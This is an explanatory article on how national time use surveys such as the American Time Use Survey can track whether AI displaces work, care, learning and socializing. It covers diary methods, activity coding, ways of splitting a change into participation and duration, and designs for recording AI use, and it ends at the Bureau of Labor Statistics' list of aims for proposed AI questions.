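# Using National Time Use Surveys to Track How AI Displaces Human Activity

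## What time use surveys record

A time use survey measures how much time people spend on activities such as paid work, childcare, housework, study, television and sleep. Its main instrument is the time diary, in which a respondent lists the activities of one full day in order and how long each lasted. Researchers and governments have collected time use data in more than a hundred countries, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In the United States, the BLS sponsors the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), and Census Bureau staff conduct the interviews. The concepts chapter of the BLS handbook *American Time Use Survey* traces the survey to a wish in the late 1990s to measure unpaid work such as childcare, eldercare and housework.

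People concerned with artificial intelligence want time use data because diaries record both paid and unpaid activities in minutes, while most statistics about AI are narrower. Companies and pollsters count users, and labor economists count jobs or the tasks within them. These counts don't show whether a parent who drafts reports with a chatbot gets home earlier, or what happens to time spent on unpaid tutoring, cooking or conversation. The breadth of diary data is especially important to those who worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and state as AI replaces human participation in them. People could lose this influence without any AI system seizing power, simply because institutions no longer depend on human activity.

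### One interview about one day

Ruth, an invented respondent, is a bookkeeper who lives with her husband and ten-year-old daughter. Her household recently finished its eighth and last interview for the Current Population Survey, the monthly US survey of employment. The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) draws its sample from such households. The Census Bureau randomly picks one person aged 15 or over from each household in the sample, and nobody else may answer for that person.

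Ruth does not choose her day either. According to the technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) release, an interviewer who needs an account of a Monday calls on the Tuesday and, if Ruth is out, tries again on later Tuesdays for up to eight weeks. The survey keeps to the assigned weekday because respondents who could choose would tend to leave out their busiest days. Weekdays also differ greatly from weekends. In 2025, 81 percent of employed people worked on an average weekday and 30 percent on an average weekend day. The survey assigns a tenth of its respondents to each weekday and a quarter to each weekend day, so about half the diaries describe a Saturday or Sunday, and statisticians weight them back to their proper share of the week.

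In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Questionnaire* (2021), the interviewer tells the respondent that this is a one-time survey of about 20 minutes, then asks about the respondent's household and job. The diary starts at 4 a.m. the previous day. The interviewer asks what the respondent was doing then, how long it lasted and what they did next, and repeats the sequence until the account reaches 4 a.m. on the day of the call. For most activities, the interviewer also asks where the respondent was and who was with them, but skips these two questions for sleep, grooming and intimate activities.

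The diary is less rigid than the rest of the interview. The interviewer helps Ruth work through gaps in her memory, asks for more detail when an answer is too vague to classify, and keeps stressing the word "yesterday" so that she does not describe a usual day instead. Twelve common activities, including sleeping, watching television and working at one's main job, have a number that the interviewer can enter quickly. For anything else, the interviewer types Ruth's own words.

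The survey loses information when people do two things at once, which they often do. Suppose Ruth listened to a podcast while she cooked. The interviewer first asks whether she can separate the two into different stretches of time. If she cannot, the interviewer asks which was the main one and records only that. The activity a person names as the main one is called the primary activity, and anything else done at the same time is a secondary activity. Travel always counts as primary, whatever else the traveler was doing.

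Childcare is the only secondary activity that ATUS regularly measures. After the diary, the interviewer asks when the respondent had a child under 13 in their care while doing something else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that adults living with a child under 13 averaged 5.1 hours a day of this secondary childcare in 2025, most commonly during leisure, which shows how much a record of primary activities can miss. ATUS has no similar question about listening to a podcast or having a chatbot open beside a spreadsheet, and whoever designs its planned AI questions has to work around that gap.

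The interviewer also asks Ruth whether she did any other activities as part of her job, because only she can say whether half an hour of paperwork at the kitchen table was household administration or unpaid overtime.

### From her words to a code

After the call, coders give each reported activity an activity code, which identifies its category. In ATUS the code has six digits, read in pairs. The data sources chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* handbook gives the example of making the bed, 020101. The 02 stands for household activities, the first 01 for housework, and the second 01 for interior cleaning. The first level has 17 major categories. Two coders work on each diary independently, and a third person settles their disagreements. All the coders also conduct interviews, so they know from experience how much detail a usable answer needs.

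The table shows the second part of Ruth's invented day, with codes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025) and *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025).

| Time | Minutes | Ruth's report | Where and with whom | Code and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:40–5:00 p.m. | 260 | Working | Workplace, co-workers | 050101 Work, main job |
| 5:00–5:30 | 30 | Driving home | Car, alone | 180501 Travel related to work |
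| 5:30–6:15 | 45 | Making dinner for my daughter | Home, daughter | 020201 Food and drink preparation |
| 6:15–6:50 | 35 | Eating dinner | Home, husband and daughter | 110101 Eating and drinking |
| 6:50–7:20 | 30 | Helping my daughter with homework | Home, daughter | 030201 Homework (household children) |
| 7:20–7:35 | 15 | Ordering groceries online | Home, alone | 070101 Grocery shopping |
| 7:35–7:50 | 15 | Paying bills on the computer | Home, alone | 020901 Financial management |
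| 7:50–9:20 | 90 | Watching a film on TV with my daughter | Home, daughter | 120303 Television and movies |
| 9:20–10:00 | 40 | Talking with my husband | Home, husband | 120101 Socializing and communicating with others |
| 10:00 p.m.–4:00 a.m. | 360 | Sleeping | Not asked | 010101 Sleeping |

Ruth spent 165 minutes of that evening cooking for her daughter, helping her with homework and watching a film with her, but only the 30 minutes of homework count as primary childcare. The coding rules treat cooking as food preparation regardless of who eats the meal. The film counts as television because Ruth could have watched it without the child. By the same reasoning, playing Monopoly with one's children counts as childcare, while playing it with one's wife and daughter counts as a game. These conventions are defensible, but readers need to know them to interpret a reported rise or fall in "childcare".

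Coders also classify an activity by its purpose, not by the tool used, so the codes for Ruth's groceries and bills do not show that she did both on a screen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that ATUS is a poor source on time spent online or at a computer. The codes alone will not show who used an AI system, but the categories stay the same while the technology changes. The 2025 lexicon places groceries ordered through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in the same category as groceries bought in a shop, so a long series on grocery shopping can continue when people change how they order.

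One diary is weak evidence of how Ruth usually spends her time, because that Monday may have been unusual. Thousands of diaries spread over the year give a fair picture of a population's average day. That average includes people who did not do the activity at all. People aged 15 and over worked an average of 3.0 hours a day in 2025, including retired people, students and everyone's days off. Full-time workers averaged 8.5 hours on the weekdays they worked. The participation rate, the share of people who did an activity on the diary day, links the average for everyone to the average for those who did it. If average working time falls, analysts can use the diaries to tell whether fewer people worked or those who worked did so for fewer hours.

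### Diaries and stylized questions

Stylized questions, which ask for a total or usual amount of time, are a cheaper way to measure time than diaries. *Contrasting Stylized Questions of Sleep with Diary Measures* gives the example of asking people how many hours they work on a typical day. ATUS includes stylized questions too. Shortly before the diary starts, the interviewer may ask Ruth how many hours a week her husband usually works.

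A question about usual working hours takes seconds to ask but is hard to answer well. Respondents have to recall several weeks, decide whether lunch and evening emails count as work, and then estimate an average. In a time use diary, they only have to report what they did the previous day, in order, and coders apply the same definition of work to everyone.

Time diaries and stylized questions, which ask people to estimate their hours, give different results. *Work Hours* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) reports that employed people estimate their working hours at 5 to 10 percent above what they record in their own diaries, and that most of the excess comes from people who claim long hours. On a 40-hour week, the excess is two to four hours. For sleep, diaries tend to give the higher figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics thinks the truth probably lies between the two, so diaries are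 not an error-free standard for judging stylized answers. *Measurement error in stylized and diary data on time use* (Kan and Pudney, 2008) compares both kinds of answer about housework from the same respondents to a British survey, and finds systematic bias in the stylized estimates and large random errors in both.

Random errors, such as catching one person on laundry day and another the day after, largely cancel out in the average of a big sample, but systematic bias remains however many people answer. A constant bias would do little harm to a study of change, because subtracting one year's figure from another's removes it. A bias that shifts between years is more worrying. For example, if AI tools blur the line between working and not working, people might estimate their hours differently even though their actual hours had stayed the same.

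Another advantage of diaries is that their entries must add up to 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. The extract from Ruth's diary covers 920 of those minutes, and the stretch from 4 a.m. to 12:40 p.m. covers the other 520. Each minute belongs to exactly one primary activity, so no activity can shrink unless another grows. If bookkeepers work 40 minutes a day less because software does part of the job, their diaries will show what fills those 40 minutes, perhaps sleep, cooking or a second job. A stylized question about working hours would capture only the decline. Even a long list of stylized questions would not establish where the time went, because the answers don't have to add up to 24 hours.

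The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) interviews each person once, so it cannot track how a person replaces one activity with another. It compares the average day of one year's respondents with the average day of the next year's, and the people who work less may not be the people who sleep more. Because each day's activities add up to 1,440 minutes, the survey can narrow down where the time went, which most data on AI cannot do, but it cannot show what caused the change.

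### Where the data come from

Time diaries are about a century old. Soviet researchers used them in the early 1920s, and the US Department of Agriculture sponsored diary studies of farm housewives in the 1920s and early 1930s. The Hungarian scholar Alexander Szalai did the most to shape the modern form. In the 1960s he organized the Multinational Time-Budget Research Project, which collected diaries in 12 capitalist and socialist countries when hardly any social research crossed the Iron Curtain. His scheme gave every activity a two-digit code. The first digit placed the activity under one of ten headings, from paid work to passive leisure, so researchers could compare a day in Bulgaria with a day in the United States.

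The University of Michigan surveyed Americans' time use in 1965, 1975–76, 1981 and 1985, and the University of Maryland did so three times between 1992 and 2001. The American Time Use Survey (ATUS), a continuous federal survey, replaced these occasional studies in January 2003. Its methods differ from theirs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that the earlier estimates are not directly comparable with its own. Researchers can build extracts from the ATUS diaries with ATUS-X, a free online tool from IPUMS, a project that harmonizes census and survey data.

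The main source for Europe is the Harmonised European Time Use Surveys (HETUS), a set of national surveys that follow common guidelines. The 2018 HETUS model diary is a paper form that divides the day into fixed intervals, whereas ATUS collects an open-ended account by telephone. The Multinational Time Use Study gathers diary data from different countries and recodes them to be comparable with each other and over time, so it is the natural starting point for questions that span decades.

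The United Nations provides a standard set of activity categories, the International Classification of Activities for Time-Use Statistics (ICATUS 2016), which its Statistical Commission endorsed in 2017. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Guide to Producing Statistics on Time Use* (2024) advises national statistical offices on how to apply it. The guide lists changes in daily life caused by new technologies among the things that regular surveys can track. It also notes that the surveys are complex and costly, that paper diaries have low response rates, and that many countries lack data as a result. Where data exist, they are most comparable between countries for broad categories. The designers of ATUS intended its codes to allow international comparison only at that level, so comparing total housework across countries is more reliable than comparing time spent paying bills.

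## Choosing which changes count as displacement

Suppose a future round of ATUS finds that parents spend ten fewer minutes a day helping with homework than in 2025. Before asking whether AI caused the fall, an analyst has to decide whether it would count as displacement. Displacement is a fall in the time people spend on an activity because a technology now does it or draws them away from it. AI can change an activity in at least five ways, and only some of them fit that definition. The examples below return to Ruth, the invented bookkeeper.

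| What AI does to the activity | Example | Minutes in the diary | Displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it | Software reconciles the accounts that Ruth used to reconcile | Fall, sometimes to zero | Yes |
| Speeds it up | Ruth drafts a report in half the time | Fall, and reappear elsewhere in her day | Partly |
| Expands it | Reports are now so cheap that her manager wants one every week | Rise | No |
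| Changes its content | Ruth checks entries that software makes | Stay the same | No, though she does less of the original work |
| Draws time away from it | Ruth talks to a chatbot in the evening instead of to her husband | Fall, while AI use rises | Yes |

Whether to count time saved when software speeds up an activity is debatable. Ruth still writes the report, but software now does the work that used to fill the minutes she saves. An analyst can reasonably count those minutes as displacement if the published figures separate them from cases in which people stopped doing the activity altogether.

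### What the five changes look like in practice

Outright replacement still seems uncommon in conversations with chatbots. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, classified about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from April 2026. Fewer than 10 percent of users were trying to hand over a whole task when the conversation concerned non-routine mental work, such as creative design, compared with more than a quarter for routine mental work. These shares are probably too low for the economy as a whole, because the sample leaves out businesses that pay to build Gemini into their own software, where one would expect much of the automation. Iscenko and colleagues also sorted chats into ATUS activities. They caution that looking up information about a task is no substitute for physically doing it, so the number of chats about recipes does not measure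 how much less people cook.

Evidence that AI speeds up work is easier to find. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 31 percent of people who had used AI at work in the previous week said it had saved them one to two hours, and a quarter said less than an hour. Studies disagree about what workers do with the time they save. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and estimated that recent users saved 3.8 percent of their working time. Workers who saved more time did not produce more, and Suh and Oh conclude that they took most of the gain as leisure on the job. By contrast, Futurism reports that in a study by the economist Anders Humlum and a coauthor, more than 80 percent of workers used the saved time to do more work, and fewer than 10 percent took time off.

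The two studies disagree about what workers do with the time they save, but workers who use it differently could still fill in the same diary. A saving of 3.8 percent would free about ten of the 260 minutes that Ruth reported as "working" that afternoon. Unless she mentioned a break, her diary would still show 260 minutes of work, whether she spent the ten minutes on coffee or on another spreadsheet. Diaries will therefore miss much of the time that AI saves during the working day.

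Work can also expand. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used ATUS diaries to compare occupations and found that people in jobs more exposed to AI worked longer after the release of ChatGPT. An eight-month study of a 200-person technology company by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests how this might happen. Laura Counts of the university's business school reports that employees took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

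The content of their work changed too. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the same study describing workers who wrote code by hand while AI generated an alternative version, or who ran several AI agents at once. The study covers one technology company, so it is weak evidence of how common this is elsewhere, but it shows a kind of change that time use surveys can miss. A programmer who moves from writing code to supervising agents reports "working" both times, and the survey records the same activity code. This matters to anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, because human control over the work could shrink without any change in the minutes recorded.

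### Becker's theory and the third-person criterion

Economists have a standard way to think about such shifts. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, treated the household as a small factory that combines goods it buys with its members' own time. What people want is the result, such as a dinner or an evening at the theatre, and each result has a full price:

full price = cost of the goods + (hours needed × value of an hour)

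Suppose Ruth's dinner takes $10 of ingredients and 45 minutes to make. If she values her time at $20 an hour, the dinner's full price is $25. An AI meal planner that cuts the time to 30 minutes lowers the full price to $20.

That change has two effects. Home cooking now takes less time, which makes it more attractive relative to a restaurant, so the family may cook more often. Economists call this a substitution effect. The family also has more time overall, which is an income effect. Becker used the same reasoning to ask how supermarkets, telephones and electric razors might have changed hours of paid work. Time-consuming pleasures took less time, which encouraged people to work less. But people could also enjoy more in a day, so they wanted more goods and had to earn more to buy them. Which effect is stronger depends on people's preferences, so it is impossible to predict from the theory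 alone whether AI at home will lengthen or shorten the working week.

Becker doubted that "leisure" was a useful category, and asked whether commuting or a business lunch was work. Reuben Gronau replied in the 1970s, in *Leisure, Home Production and Work*, that housework and leisure respond differently to changes in people's circumstances, so analysts lose information by merging them. Economists separate the two with the third-person criterion, which Iscenko and colleagues trace to a 1934 work by Margaret Reid. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which estimates the value of household production, defines the criterion as whether someone would pay a person from outside the home to do the activity. Childcare counts as household production because many parents pay for it, and watching television counts as leisure because nobody pays someone else to do it for them.

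Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) suggest in *AI, household time, and productivity* that the outsider in this test might now be an algorithm. The test would then identify the activities that AI could replace in principle. Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) note in *LifeVal*, an OpenAI evaluation of AI on everyday consumer tasks, that a model can give advice about sleeping and eating but "cannot sleep for you or eat for you". AI can still draw people away from such activities or change how they do them.

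Learning and socializing fit the criterion badly. Someone else can write a student's essay but can't do the learning the essay was meant to produce. When a person talks to a chatbot instead of a friend, AI replaces the friend, but the person is still talking. In both areas, an analyst has to specify which human contribution matters before measuring its loss.

Tasks can also move between paid and unpaid work. Becker observed that men in the 1920s often went to a barber for a shave, and that safety razors moved this task into the home. In Project Syndicate in 2024, Diane Coyle gave self-checkouts and tax software as newer examples. With self-checkout, a cashier loses minutes of paid work, and customers spend some of their own time scanning groceries. An analyst who looked only at paid work would conclude that machines had taken over all of the cashier's lost work, although customers now do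 part of it.

### Why a faster task can take more time

A time-saving tool can increase or decrease the total time spent on an activity. A family's cooking time, for example, is the number of dinners it cooks multiplied by the minutes each one takes. A hypothetical family cooks four dinners a week at 60 minutes each, or 240 minutes in total, until a tool cuts each dinner to 40 minutes.

- If the family still cooks four dinners, its cooking time falls to 160 minutes.
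- If it cooks six, the time stays at 240 minutes.
- If it cooks seven, the time rises to 280 minutes, although every dinner is quicker.

Economists measure the response with the elasticity, ε. If the number of dinners is proportional to t^(−ε), where t is the minutes per dinner, total cooking time is proportional to t^(1−ε). A faster tool therefore reduces total time if ε is below 1 and increases it if ε is above 1. The family that goes from four dinners to seven has an elasticity of about 1.4. Higher standards can have the same effect without extra dinners if the family uses the tool to attempt harder recipes. Iscenko and colleagues expect many of AI's benefits at home to be better or more varied results instead of saved time.

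*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) applies a model of this kind to web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. The paper calls an activity a "time luxury" if people spend more time on it when it becomes more efficient, and a "time necessity" if they spend less. Blank and colleagues estimate that households that took up ChatGPT spent more time on leisure browsing and about as long as before on productive sites, such as those for education and job search, even counting time on ChatGPT as productive. They infer that ChatGPT made the productive tasks faster and freed time for leisure.

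The inference is plausible but incomplete. Minutes of productive browsing did not fall and total browsing rose, so the extra leisure minutes must have come from activities outside the data, perhaps phone use, television or sleep. Full-day diaries could help identify those activities. The estimate is also implausibly large, since at face value it means that leisure browsing more than quadrupled.

### Splitting a change into participation and duration

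The participation rate helps to tell some of these changes apart, since replacement tends to reduce the number of people who do an activity and speeding up tends to reduce the time each one takes. If T is the average time across everyone, p the participation rate and d the average minutes among participants, then

T = p × d

and the change between two years splits exactly into two parts:

change in T = (change in p × average d) + (average p × change in d)

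Here "average" means halfway between the two years' values.

In an invented survey of students, 40 percent did homework on the diary day in the earlier year, averaging 90 minutes, so T was 36 minutes. In the later year, 30 percent did homework, averaging 100 minutes, so T was 30 minutes. The fall in participation contributes −0.10 × 95, or −9.5 minutes, and the rise in duration contributes 0.35 × 10, or +3.5 minutes, which together give the 6-minute fall in T.

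If AI replaces homework for some students, the average time among those who still do it can rise even if none of them works harder. Suppose that of every 100 students in the earlier year, 30 did 100 minutes and 10 did 60 minutes. If those ten stop and nobody else changes anything, participation falls from 40% to 30% and the average among participants rises from 90 to 100 minutes, as in the figures above. The average rises only because it no longer includes the students who did the least homework.

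With one diary per person, a fall in the participation rate from 40 to 30 percent could mean either that some students gave up homework or that the same students now do it on fewer days. The formula separates the two parts of a change, but it does not show what caused either one.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

All these choices affect the result, so an analyst should make them before seeing the data. The table gives one defensible set.

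| Area | Main outcome | Whose diaries | Read alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Minutes of paid work in all jobs, at home or elsewhere, excluding commuting | People aged 25 to 64 | Housework and shopping |
| Care | Minutes of childcare as a primary activity | Adults living with a child under 13 | Secondary childcare |
| Learning | Minutes of homework and research for a class | Students aged 15 and over, in term time | Time in class |
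| Socializing | Minutes of socializing and communicating as a primary activity | Everyone aged 15 and over | Leisure time alone |

For each outcome, the analyst would report participation and duration as well as the average. Other definitions of the outcomes are reasonable. Jiang and colleagues, for example, count eating as work when it is part of the job but exclude social activities at the workplace. They found similar results when they included these activities and commuting. Participants in a National Academies workshop pointed out that even the working day is hard to classify, since people at work also look for plumbers and talk about football.

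The time spent on an activity is also a poor measure of its importance. Yang and colleagues considered ranking consumer tasks by time spent but decided against it, because choosing health insurance or preparing a tax return takes little time but can matter a great deal. If a family let AI make such decisions, its time diary would hardly change. Researchers who want to track this kind of displacement need to name the decisions in advance and measure them another way.

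Analysts who choose outcomes after seeing the data will find some large changes that are due to chance. Researchers commonly treat a change as real if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. ATUS has more than 400 types of activity. If AI had affected none of them, an analyst who tested 400 would still expect about 20 to meet that threshold, and could easily pick the largest change and wrongly attribute it to AI.

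With four main outcomes, the chance of at least one false finding is about 19 percent if the outcomes vary independently. Tightening the threshold for each to 1.25 percent brings the overall chance to 5 percent or less. But splitting each outcome by sex, by three age groups and by weekday or weekend raises the number of comparisons to 48.

The analyst should also commit to counting only a fall in the main outcome as displacement, and report a rise as expansion. AI can plausibly lengthen or shorten almost any activity, so someone who accepts either a rise or a fall in childcare as a sign of displacement could find support in nearly any result. Surprising patterns elsewhere in the diaries are still worth pursuing. Because ATUS runs every year, an analyst who notices one in this year's data can record it as a prediction and test it on next year's.

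## Recording AI use in a diary

After choosing which outcomes to measure, an analyst needs to find out who used AI, when and for what. Many studies infer this from people's jobs. They give each occupation an AI exposure score, which measures how far its tasks overlap with what AI can do, and assume that people in high-scoring jobs use AI more. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares such scores with workers' own answers in a nationally representative US survey, which has asked about generative AI since August 2024. The scores explained only part of the variation in use across occupations and tasks. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used generative AI. One bookkeeper may therefore use AI while another with the same exposure score does not, and researchers can find this out only by asking or observing them.

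### Where AI use goes in the current codes

The 2025 ATUS lexicon has no code for using AI. Its closest entries are a few examples that mention Alexa or the Amazon Echo speaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts these into six categories according to what the person was doing. Making a shopping list on Alexa counts as household planning, comparing car prices as comparison shopping, hearing the news as listening to the radio, and asking an Echo to call one's mother as a telephone call to a family member.

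Coders would probably treat chatbots the same way. The lexicon has no chatbot examples, so the codes below are inferences from its closest examples.

| What the person does | Probable code | Nearest example in the lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks a chatbot for recipes for the week | 020902 Household and personal organization and planning | Planning household meals |
| Ruth has it draft a memo at the office | 050101 Work, main job | Writing memos |
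| A college student has it explain a chemistry problem | 060301 Research or homework for a degree class | Studying |
| A widower chats with it in the evening for company | 120308 Computer use for leisure | Participating in a chat room |

Small differences would change the code. If a pan is already on the stove when Ruth asks for the recipe, the whole episode counts as food preparation. If she uses the chatbot to check her daughter's fractions, the time counts as helping a child with homework.

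The widower's case is the hardest. Every example under socializing and communicating involves other people, so a coder who knew the facts would probably choose leisure computer use. That category also includes web browsing, checking Facebook and writing software for fun, so a rise in it would be weak evidence of growing AI use. But if he told the interviewer he had been "texting with a friend", the coder would put his evening in the same category as telephone calls with friends, and an analyst would count it as human contact. Similarly, someone who calls a company and reaches an AI system may well report talking to a customer service representative, which also has a code.

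ATUS records no secondary activity except childcare, so an AI-assisted activity generally appears in the diary only when the person names it as the main thing they were doing. If someone consults a chatbot now and then during a longer activity, the survey doesn't record the chatbot use.

### What European diaries add

In *Time Use Diary Design for Our Times*, Sullivan, Gershuny and Lamote de Grignon Perez describe a fuller diary, which they regard as the gold standard for national surveys. The paper form follows the guidelines of HETUS, the European surveys, and has a row for every ten minutes of the day. In separate columns, respondents record what they were doing, anything else they were doing at the same time, where they were and who was with them. The 2015 British version added columns for whether they were using a smartphone, tablet or computer and how much they enjoyed each ten minutes.

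Sullivan and colleagues built an online diary along the same lines and used it with a nationally representative British sample in March and April 2023. Adults recorded an average of 18 minutes a day using a computer as their primary activity, or 28 minutes including secondary activities. In the device column, however, they recorded using a tablet or desktop computer for 200 minutes a day. For 181 of those minutes, they hadn't mentioned computing in either activity column. They may have thought of that time as working, shopping or watching a film.

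A survey that collected only primary activities would have found less than a tenth of the computer time. AI use is likely to be at least as hard to detect, because people mostly open a chatbot to get something else done. The device column would not solve the problem by itself, because someone asking a chatbot about a rash would tick the same box as someone reading the football scores.

The online diary also lets entries in each column start and stop independently, whereas in ATUS the main activity sets the timing of everything recorded alongside it. Sullivan and colleagues give the example of a 15-minute snack during five hours of work, which a diary tied to the main activity would either record as lasting five hours or miss. In their 2023 data, the average day had 16.8 episodes when only a change in primary activity started a new one, and 24.0 when a change in any column did. Adding the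 device column raised the number from 21.4 to 23.0, so people often pick up or put down a device without changing anything else.

Sullivan and colleagues write that their testing so far suggests that adding columns neither makes more work for respondents nor worsens their answers, though they are assessing their own design. An online form can also require people to complete every column, including those often left blank in paper diaries, but this may lead some respondents to guess. The group has developed a version for telephone interviews, so ATUS could in principle adopt it, at the risk of a break in a series that goes back to 2003.

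### Five ways to record it

Suppose Ruth worked for 260 minutes on Monday afternoon, including 20 minutes drafting a memo with a chatbot, and cooked for 45 minutes, including 5 minutes asking it about a recipe. She used AI for 25 minutes in total. The table shows how that use would probably appear under five diary designs. The costs are rough judgments.

| Design | Probable record of Ruth's 25 minutes | Cost | What it misses |
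|---|---|---|---|
| New activity code for AI use | Nothing, because she reports "working" and "making dinner" | Little interview time, but a possible break in older categories | Nearly all AI use that serves another purpose |
| Secondary-activity field | 25 minutes if she mentions it, otherwise nothing | A longer interview and more coding | Uses too brief or routine to mention |
| AI tick box for each episode | 305 minutes in ATUS, or about 30 in a diary with ten-minute rows | One more question per episode | How much of the episode involved AI |
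| Questions after the diary | "Yes, for writing and cooking" | A minute or two | Timing and duration, unless the interviewer asks |
| Linked device logs | 5 minutes, if only her own phone is linked | Consent, software and privacy safeguards | Her employer's computer, her purpose, and people who refuse |

A new activity code is a poor way to measure AI use at work, and it could distort the figures for paid work. If some respondents started to record "using ChatGPT" separately from "working", those minutes would no longer count as paid work, and work would appear to fall although nobody had worked less. A new code would be much more useful for companionship, where talking to the AI is the activity. A separate leisure code for conversation with an AI would record this use cheaply, provided that interviewers also learned to ask whether a "friend" mentioned by a respondent was a person.

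A secondary-activity field could capture AI use that would be missed if diaries recorded only primary activities. In the 2023 British data, people reported 30 minutes a day of childcare as a primary activity and another 31 minutes as a secondary activity. But people may be less likely to report AI use than childcare, because they may not think of it as an activity. Someone who has had an AI assistant open all day at work may not think to mention it, just as they wouldn't mention their keyboard.

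A tick box has the great advantage of prompting everyone equally, but it can mark a long episode as AI use when the person used AI only briefly, as with Ruth's 305 minutes. An interviewer could correct most of this error by asking how many minutes the AI use took. If a telephone diary has about 17 episodes and each extra question takes five seconds, the box would add just under a minute and a half to a 20-minute interview. Not asking the question for sleep and grooming would save some of that time.

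Asking about only a few episodes would take even less interview time. ATUS did something similar in its well-being module, which ran between 2010 and 2013 and asked people how they had felt during a sample of the day's activities. If an interviewer picked three of 17 episodes at random, each would have about an 18 percent chance of selection. That is enough to estimate averages for a large sample, but it would usually miss a respondent's only half-hour of AI use.

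Logs time AI use to the second and don't depend on anyone's memory, but they seldom show what it was for. Bick and colleagues find that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities common to many occupations. A request to polish an email looks much the same whether the email is for a client or a child's teacher. Logs also omit the rest of the day, which displacement research needs. They would be most useful for a volunteer subsample who also kept a diary, as a check on what everyone else reports.

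### How accurate the answers would be

Wearable cameras offer a good test of diaries. Gershuny, Harms, Doherty and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Self-Report Time-Use Diaries against Objective Instruments in Real Time*, recruited 148 volunteers to fill in the British HETUS diary while wearing a camera. The camera took roughly two pictures a minute, or 1,500 to 2,000 over the waking day, and 131 people returned both a usable diary and usable camera records. The comparison strongly supported the diaries, for both group averages and individuals. People who agree to wear a camera all day are probably more conscientious than most, so the study may somewhat overstate how accurate diaries usually are.

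People are much worse at estimating their screen time. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) pooled studies that had both self-reports and device logs. The average correlation was 0.38, which means the self-reports account for about 14 percent of the variation in logged use.

AI use is more like screen time than like cooking or commuting, because it comes in short bursts, often in the middle of something else, and people have little reason to remember how long each one lasted. I expect people to answer more accurately when asked whether they used AI during a given episode yesterday than when asked for total minutes, let alone minutes in a typical week. Self-reported minutes of AI use shouldn't be treated as precise until someone has compared them with logs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs studies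 of this general kind. In *Submission of Materials for ATUS Time and Activity Recall Research*, Williams and Kaplan (2024) requested approval for a study of how respondents recall their activities and times that would take participants 410 hours in total.

### What counts as using AI

Respondents can report only what they notice, so a survey can limit its count to conscious use, where the person knows that AI is involved. This rule includes asking a chatbot to plan a holiday but excludes an email program's silent spam filtering. Respondents don't have to guess whether their software uses AI, and interviewers can give a clear answer when people ask whether something counts.

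When a diary records only the AI use that people notice, a change in awareness can look like a change in use. Suppose people use AI on 50 percent of days and notice it nine times out of ten, so they report it on 45 percent of days. Two years later they use it on 60 percent of days, but because it is now built into their word processors, they notice it only seven times out of ten. They report it on 42 percent of days, so the survey shows a decline even though use rose. Reported use can also rise when actual use has not, if software companies put an "AI" label on features that people have used for years.

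The wording of the definition matters for the same reason. The Census Bureau found in March 2026 that about 55 percent of US workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. Its survey defines AI broadly, by what computational systems can do. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, suggests a narrower introduction for other federal surveys that covers only generative AI and gives ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Midjourney as examples. It also suggests a question with separate answers for chatbots, AI features embedded in other software, and systems that attempt multi-step computer projects independently.

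Separate answers like these would also be useful in a time use survey, because they would show whether a change in total use came from one kind of tool. The foundation warns that its definition may need updating as products change. It also argues that keeping definitions consistent over time is perhaps the best reason for the government to collect these data. These aims conflict, because each update makes the new figures less comparable with the old. When the wording has to change, the usual remedy is to give a random half of respondents the old version and the rest the new one for a while, then measure the difference.

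AI agents can carry out a series of steps without supervision while the user does something else, and a diary should record only the user's time. Suppose Ruth spends five minutes at the end of her workday telling an agent to reconcile a month of accounts. She drives home and makes dinner while it runs for two hours, then checks the result for ten minutes after the meal. Her diary should show five minutes of work, then travel, cooking and eating, then ten more minutes of work. Adding the agent's two hours would push her day past 24 hours. Diaries have always handled washing machines this way, recording the time people spend loading and folding but not the time the machine runs.

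If Ruth had stayed at her desk waiting for the agent, her time would have fallen under ATUS's existing code for waiting associated with working. To learn about the two hours, the interviewer would need to ask separately whether any AI system had been doing tasks for her while she did something else. It would be best to ask which tasks rather than how many hours they took, since the agent's running time is a poor guide to how long Ruth would have needed.

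None of these questions will detect the most complete form of displacement. If Ruth's employer buys a system that reconciles the accounts without her, she has no AI use to report. Her diary may show shorter hours or a different job, but an analyst comparing AI users with non-users would count her as a non-user. Because the questions cover only what people do with AI themselves, reported use can fall while AI takes over more of the work. Anyone concerned with gradual disempowerment therefore has reason to track the activities themselves at least as closely as the answers to the AI questions.

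### The proposed questions in the American Time Use Survey

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) invited comments on a plan to add AI questions to ATUS. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) quotes the notice at length. The Bureau wants to start in January 2027 and continue for two years, and to publish tables and anonymized individual records. It gives four aims for the questions, which are to identify:

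- whether people have used AI tools
- which tasks they use them for
- how use varies between demographic and occupational groups
- how use relates to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure

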